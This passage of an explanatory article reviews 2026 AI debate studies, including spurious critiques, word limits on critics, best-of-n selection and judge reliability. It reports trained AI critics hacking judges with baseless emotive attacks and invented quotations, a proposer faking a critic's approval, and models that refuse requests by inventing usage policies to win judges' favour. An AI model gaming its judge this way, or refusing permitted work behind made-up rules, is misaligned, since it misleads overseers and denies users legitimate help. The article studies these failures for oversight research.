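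Transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, complaining for instance that one "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". Wells and colleagues call these attacks spurious critiques. In the four-turn protocol, the critic would first agree that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn. By then the proposer had used its only reply on a critique that contained nothing to answer. The critic behaved this way even though the debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth.

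This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The critic won with a vague accusation rather than a large number of claims, so it isn't claim flooding. Refuting the accusation still takes more work than making it. Calling a proof incomplete takes one sentence, while showing that nothing is missing requires going through the whole solution, and the judge has to follow. The critic also doesn't name a step for the judge to check. The accusation may even be true but irrelevant, since these questions require an answer, not a proof.

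A limit on the number of claims would not stop a critic that makes only one. Each turn was already limited to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, which still left room for insults. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic at Google DeepMind that won by writing at length, a problem that a word limit can address more directly.

Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

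### Better solutions from a worse judge

The proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its correct work. It learns from differences between its attempts, so it can still learn from a harsh judge.

Suppose 80 per cent of the solutions to a question are right. At first the judge accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Once the critic attacks everything, the judge accepts 20 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts falls from 76 per cent to 35 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Yet a right solution is four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions.

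These invented figures also show how learning could stall. The gap between right and wrong solutions has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 15. About 23 per cent of the time, the judge would reject all eight attempts at a question, and the proposer would learn nothing from them. If the critic's attacks worked equally well on right and wrong solutions, the proposer would learn nothing about mathematics from the verdicts.

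Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training, and they think the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens for that reason. The proposer could then have gained accuracy just by learning to fit its reasoning within the limit. That would help under any of the four methods, and accuracy did rise under all of them.

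Wells and colleagues suggest that a dishonest critic might be acceptable if developers want only the proposer's solutions, since they would probably use the trained model without a debate. But AI debate is also meant for checking answers, and a judge that rejects most correct answers is useless for that. Developers might not notice the problem, because most of the tasks they care about have no known answers. To detect it, they would have to test the judge regularly on questions whose answers they know.

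The critic's habits might also spread to the model's other work. David Africa, a former debating champion who has run debate experiments with AI, warned in the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) that training a model to act as an aggressive debater might "leak bad propensities".

### Taking away the last word

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules for the baseless attacks. The critic gains by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, whether or not it is, and has no incentive to be honest. The critic also speaks last in both protocols. Because these problems come from the rules, the team expects similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks.

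Policy debate has rules that address the second problem. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* explains that debaters may not introduce new arguments in their rebuttals, and that the affirmative team, which has to prove its case, speaks first and last. Under these rules, the proposer would have the final turn, and the judge would ignore a late attack that the critic could have made earlier. However, the judge has to enforce the ban on new arguments, and a judge swayed by emotive language might not.

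Ethan Elasky, a former school debater who now studies AI debate, proposed training the judge to enforce such a rule. He would require both sides to set out their whole case at the start, and afterwards allow only direct responses to something new. This suits a short mathematical solution, but not an argument too long to write out. For debates that follow one claim at a time, he suggested letting either debater give up a little reward for another round, so that a proposer who faced a new attack in the last turn could answer it.

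One of the two repairs Wells and colleagues suggest is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. But someone has to decide whether the proposer is right. If the same weak judge decides, a critic that can pass off a bad critique as a good one may also escape the penalty, and the proposer has a reason to call every critique spurious.

The other fix is to have both debaters write their final statements simultaneously. This would stop the critic from reading the proposer's last statement before writing its own, but the critic could still save its attack for the end, when the proposer can't reply. Elasky made the same point and would combine simultaneous statements with the ban on late arguments.

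Wells and colleagues have begun experimenting with changes to the game but have not published a test of either repair. They don't know whether such changes would produce a robust protocol or whether subtler failures would keep appearing. The closest tests are side experiments by Kenton and colleagues. Giving the proposer the last word helped only when they deliberately weakened the judge, and allowing draws did no better than having no critic. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned slowly.

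### Picking the best of 20 attempts

Training is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). They had a model write many attempts and kept the ones that did best with the judge. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both proposer and critic, and a smaller Qwen model was the judge. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, and computer-checkable proofs in Lean.

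For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That is more than 50,000 texts, at a cost of about $500. To imitate stronger training, the researchers drew n solutions at random, allowing repeats, and kept the one the judge scored highest. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance of keeping it is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

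The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above the solution, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below it. The judge's favourite solution therefore wins 2 per cent of the time with one draw and 33 per cent with 20. The critic can select the most damaging critique in the same way.

On the programming problems, stronger selection without a critic made the chosen program more likely to be accepted by the judge but less likely to work. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, and a rebuttal again helped. On the Lean proofs, a rebuttal made the judge accept more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Letting the proposer think more worked better than debate on these proofs.

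Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than using unselected ones, had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the solutions. This is consistent with the training runs, because selection can find only what Sonnet already writes fairly often, whereas training can gradually move a model towards behaviour it almost never showed before. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't develop a trick that works on all of them.

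Even when Arcadia Alignment did not select among critiques, it scored each solution by averaging the judge's scores over all 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that much of the benefit came from this averaging, which is another reason not to expect too much from a single critique.

The critics were told never to concede, and on the programming problems they had to present one to three flaws. They had no private space for reasoning, so the judge could see them looking for flaws. When a critic raised several supposed flaws and then withdrew them, the judge became suspicious even if the last one was real, so the extra claims hurt the critic's own side.

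In one programming problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star with several arms and moves at random. The program must calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. Sonnet's program used a formula that Sonnet had checked against only one example. In one critique, the critic tried four small cases, concluded each time that the formula happened to be right, and insisted that it must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct.

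In another critique, the critic used the example of a star with two arms of one point each. It claimed that the walk takes 4 steps on average while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct average is 5, because the first step reaches one point and getting from there to the other takes 4 more on average, so both the formula and the critic's calculation were wrong. The judge in this experiment had to answer in one word without any working, so it had little chance of noticing the critic's error.

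### Judges that stop checking

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge who can see both the problem and the proposed solution. They didn't train the debaters. The critic read the solution and chose whether to agree with it, and then both debaters spoke simultaneously for two rounds. They compared this with consultancy, in which only the proposer spoke.

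The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 60.8 per cent of solutions were right, a judge that accepted them all would have 60.8 per cent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had itself worked through the problem.

| Debater and judge | Task | Score: consultancy | Score: debate | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
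|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges but not the last two. In the first three pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was on its own. In the last two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. These two judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. When the debate stopped after the critic's opening, one judge checked in only 16 per cent of cases and the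 other in 25 per cent. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of a better critic from that of a more diligent judge.

Even the diligent judges may have relied heavily on the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a rewritten account from June, reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 87.5 per cent when the critic was right and 46.6 per cent when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, but the researchers suspect "rubber stamping". The checking rates in the table can't rule this out because they cover only correct verdicts.

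The June account also adds mathematics questions. On these, with the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution and no speeches. The proposer's extra speeches had misled the judge, and the critic only offset that effect.

Copying the critic worked in these experiments because the critics were fairly honest. They mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, not by inventing flaws in correct ones. For the three judges that benefited, debate cut the rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of rejecting correct ones roughly unchanged. Training a critic to win, as Wells and colleagues did, leads it to invent flaws in correct solutions, and a judge that copies such a critic will reject them.

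Later speeches made almost no difference to the judges that benefited, whose verdicts after the full debate matched those after the critic's opening 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Stopping after one critique would save money and prevent late surprise attacks, but it would leave the proposer unable to answer a baseless attack, which was a weakness of Wells and colleagues' two-turn protocol.

One commenter objected that a critic free to agree is more like a second grader than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues replied that they want to train debaters under both kinds of rules. In their version, the winner gains and the loser loses when the debaters disagree. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if the solution is wrong.

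This would give the critic a reason to accept a correct solution. Under the usual rules, a critic that concedes gets nothing, so even a slim chance of fooling the judge makes an attack worthwhile. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and agreeing on a correct solution scores 0. A baseless attack that succeeds with probability p then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if the attack fools the judge more than half the time. The new reward could therefore discourage baseless attacks early in training, while the judge still rejects most of them. It would not stop them once the judge rejects most correct solutions, as the Llama judge seems to have done by the end of its four-turn run.

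## Google DeepMind's word limits on the critic

The critic that learned to make baseless attacks on mathematics solutions could write several hundred words per turn. In a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words or fewer, and the judge stayed fairly reliable. The result is the most direct evidence so far on whether length limits help in AI debate.

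The researchers trained one model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. The questions had known answers and resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. On its own, the judge answered about 66 per cent of them correctly. The proposer started slightly below that but soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

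The proposer wrote a solution, the critic replied, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic could therefore earn some reward from an attack that won only one or two votes.

Like Wells and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues write in a blog post about the experiment that they can accept a critic that lies, because they would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a client's case as strongly as possible, whether or not the client is guilty.

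### The critic without a limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's texts grew much longer and it soon won on almost all the problems. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to verbosity bias, which other researchers had already measured in some AI judges. According to their post, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They published no word counts, win rates or accuracy figures for these runs.

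A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests why a critic that learned to win by writing more on one problem could do the same on nearly every other. They trained some proposers with the judge's verdicts and others with the known answers, using only a fifth of the problems. Skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that this is because a judge makes much the same mistakes on every question, while each question needs different mathematics.

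If the critic always wins, the proposer's attempts also all get the same result, so it can't learn which ones were better. That would explain why accuracy stopped rising, but not why it collapsed. Perhaps the few votes the proposer still won depended on something other than whether its answers were correct.

Kenton and colleagues did not count claims, so it is unclear whether the long critiques were claim flooding. The critic could have made many accusations or repeated one at length. Its standard instructions were to name a single decisive error and then stop.

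### Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words

Kenton and colleagues stated the limit in the critic's instructions and deducted a penalty in proportion to the excess. In simplified form, the critic's reward was

(1 − r) − λ × max(0, w − L),

where r is the share of votes for the proposer, w is the number of words in the critique, L is the limit and λ is the penalty per extra word. They don't give the value of λ. If it were 0.002, going 50 words over the limit would cost 0.1, slightly less than the 0.125 that one more vote is worth. The critic would then gain by exceeding the limit whenever the extra words won it another vote. A mild penalty therefore leaves room for a longer explanation that the judge needs, but it leaves the same room for padding that the judge likes.

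The limit applied only to the text that the judge and proposer could see. The critic could reason in private at any length, so the limit restricted its explanation of a flaw but not its search for one. College debaters get around time limits by speaking faster, which doesn't work against a word limit.

Without these limits, the critic won almost every debate. For the 100-word limit, Kenton and colleagues also paired proposers and critics from different stages of training to measure when each side stopped learning. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training, and the proposer after about 40 per cent.

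They compared debate with training a proposer on the judge's verdicts alone and with training it on the known answers. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on problems not used for training.

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate with a word limit | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods, a modest gain of two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is higher than the peak without a critic. They concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

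After the peak, the proposer's accuracy fell without a critic while the judge's votes for it kept rising, but accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers who lack the answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts, then

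MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones scores 0.73. If it later accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 90 to 79 per cent, but its MCC falls to 0.34. The MCC fell steadily in training without a critic and held up for much longer in debate.

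Without a critic, the proposer learned to include commentary that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such commentary by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less.

One of these solutions answers a problem in which a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next, got 128, and added a made-up report that the critic had found no flaws. The judge accepted the answer. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others, so the correct answer is 704. A critic could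 point this out in about 30 words, well within the tightest limit.

The proposer changed more slowly in debate than in the runs without a critic, which may have delayed some of the judge hacking. To keep training with two players stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't test whether slower training delays judge hacking.

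The experiment also can't identify the best limit. Kenton and colleagues ran each of the three limits once, plus a fourth run with different instructions for the critic, and pooled the runs because they gave similar results. They tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so the critic might start winning every debate at 200 words or at 2,000.

### Quibbles, bluffs and invented quotations

The limits did not make the critic honest. Late in training it often pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, and these critiques convinced the judge. But it also quibbled about the wording of problems, for example whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles won some votes but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, as its instructions required. By the end it rarely did, because conceding earned it nothing.

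With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and used more bold type. It occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. In their post, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in which the critic used capital letters to demand a verdict against a supposedly catastrophic flaw. The spurious critiques that Wells and colleagues found were similar.

A short bluff can still take a long time to check. In one debate, the proposer correctly found the values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The critic replied in about 80 words. It announced a "single, outcome-changing error", then complained that the proposer had contradicted itself, applied an equation too widely, rejected x = 1 for a bad reason and failed to rule out other answers. The judge needed well over 1,000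 words to work through these complaints before rejecting them, more than 12 times the length of the bluff and close to Brandolini's order of magnitude. The word limit kept the judge's task manageable by restricting how many such complaints the critic could make.

A judge that can't do this much checking is easier to fool. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The judge often believed the critic, even though its instructions told it to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution.

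Software could catch the invented quotations by searching for them in the proposer's solution, as Khan and colleagues did with quotations from stories. This search would not catch a false claim about what the question meant.

### Why a rebuttal helped only the weakened judge

In some runs, Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer a third turn to answer the critic, under the same kind of word limit. They expected this to help most when the judge could not solve the problems itself, and with the weakened judge it did. The judge stayed reliable longest with a rebuttal, and longer with only a critic than with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the weakened judge and a rebuttal, it was nearly as high as with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

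In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage. That judge could reason at length and rejected the bluff about logarithms without help from the proposer. The weakened judge could not make such checks and had to rely on the debaters' statements. The proposer wrote the original text, so it can deny an invented quotation in one sentence. In this case, refuting a false claim takes about as few words as making it, and far fewer than a full check by the judge.

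The transcripts are less reassuring than the accuracy figures. The proposer's rebuttals also used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, so some of the benefit may have come from the proposer's rhetoric cancelling out the critic's. In the example Kenton and colleagues chose to illustrate a useful rebuttal, the critic named no error and only asked the judge to look carefully at a piece of calculus. The proposer called the critique baseless. The judge correctly accepted the solution in four sentences without mentioning the rebuttal, and might have reached the same verdict without it.

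The proposer could still learn to solve problems when the critic fooled the weakened judge. In another run, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. Throughout training, the critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed them. The proposer nevertheless learned to ignore its instructions and answer correctly, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debates with ordinary instructions. This supports the view that training can tolerate a dishonest critic if developers keep only the solutions, although an instruction to mislead is a milder test than a model that has learned to deceive.

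### When 100 words are too few

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short critique may not explain a subtle error well enough for the judge to understand it. The word limit could then lead the judge to accept a wrong solution.

One of their own transcripts shows how this might happen. The problem concerns three positive numbers x, y and z, and two quantities made from their ratios:

E = x/y + y/z + z/x and F = y/x + z/y + x/z.

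E and F add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of their product. The proposer called the three ratios in E a, b and c. These multiply to 1 and are the three roots of a cubic equation, the values at which its curve meets zero. The proposer showed that E can't be less than about 3.62, because the curve would then have no turning points and couldn't meet zero three times. It then wrongly assumed that E could equal 3.62, which gives a product of about 15.86. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so the proposer's answer is too low by less than 1 per cent.

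The critic used about 70 of the 100 words it was allowed. It correctly stated that the cubic has only one real root when E is 3.62, but it didn't explain why. The judge supplied the missing argument in a very long response and rejected the solution. The weakened judge could not have done this in fewer than 50 words.

A critique that proved the answer wrong might read as follows:

> The answer of 15.86 requires E(8 − E) = 15.86, so E must be about 3.62 or 4.38. If E is 3.62, the slope of the cubic with roots a, b and c is three times a perfect square, so the curve never turns downwards and meets zero at only one value. The three roots must therefore be equal. Because abc = 1, each root is 1, and their sum E is 3, not 3.62. If E is 4.38, then 1/a + 1/b + 1/c is 3.62. These three numbers also multiply to 1, so the same argument shows that their sum must be 3. Neither value of E is possible,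 so no positive x, y and z give 15.86, and the answer is wrong.

This takes a little over 120 words, so it breaks the 100-word limit but fits within 150. A judge who didn't know what the slope of a curve is, or why three roots might coincide, would need a longer explanation. A shorter version might fit into 100 words, but the judge would have to fill in more of the reasoning.

The last part of the critique is necessary because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer. In this example, the critic has to rule out both values of E that would give 15.86.

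The results show no sign that a 50-word limit hurt performance much compared with a 150-word limit. If many critiques had needed more room, the run with the longer limit should have done better, but Kenton and colleagues found similar peaks for both. They did only one run at each limit, though, so they could have missed a small difference. Debate also stayed 2.6 percentage points below training on the known answers, and they don't know why. One possible cause is that some critiques were too short to convince the judge.

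### Alternatives to a word limit

Limiting the proposer instead made results worse. Kenton and colleagues tried training without a critic but with solutions divided into numbered steps, each with a character limit, so the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the formatting diverted effort from the mathematics. A length limit therefore isn't helpful in itself, but it helped when it removed one debater's advantage over the other.

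The researchers also showed the judge two solutions side by side and asked it to pick the better one. The proposer learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness, even though a correct solution might make the flaws in a wrong one easier to see. Critics that did not learn alongside the proposer performed about as well as no critic, or worse.

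A stronger judge seems more promising, since the standard judge resisted bluffs that fooled the weakened one. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the judge's ability was above some threshold. But AI debate is meant to let a weaker judge supervise stronger systems, so developers can't always rely on finding a better judge. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that enough training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will expose its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

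Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to rate answers to general requests, and trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then trained other models to score highly with the small judges. When the small judge scored immediately, its scores rose but those of gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the small judge reasoned first, both rose, which looked like real improvement.

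When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This also worked on judges not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a Llama model with eight billion parameters won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. No critic argued against these answers. A critic could have said in one sentence, within any of the word limits, that the policy did not exist, though the judge might not have believed it.

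### Questions without checkable answers

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics so that they could tell when the judge was wrong. But debate is meant for tasks with no known answers, such as open-ended research or summarising a long record of what an AI agent did. If developers had the answers, they could train on them instead.

Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find it harder on such tasks to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments. The judge that rejected the bluff about logarithms could test each complaint by substituting numbers, but it could not test the complaint that a research plan lacks originality that way. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that when judges have no reference answer, their verdicts don't reliably track correctness once they have seen a proposed answer. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if the judge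 checks its claims, but they tested only tasks that a computer could mark, and they describe any extension to other tasks as a hypothesis.

The mathematics experiment may have been unusually hard for the judge because only the final answer counted. When the judge found a flaw in a solution, it often had to work out the right answer itself. A judge that also scored the reasoning could penalise the flaw directly.

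A limit of 100 words may also suit mathematics better than other subjects. One error can make a mathematical answer wrong, so a critic needs to explain only that error. A weak research plan may have a dozen small faults, none of them decisive. With 100 words, a critic would have to leave most of them out or list them without explanation. A longer limit would let it explain them, but would also give a dishonest critic room to make many false criticisms.

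For these tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, to estimate whether debate is working. This could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge. But GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of the Llama model that invented usage policies, even though GPT-4.1 had also played no part in training it. Researchers would still need to read some answers themselves, as Liu and colleagues did.
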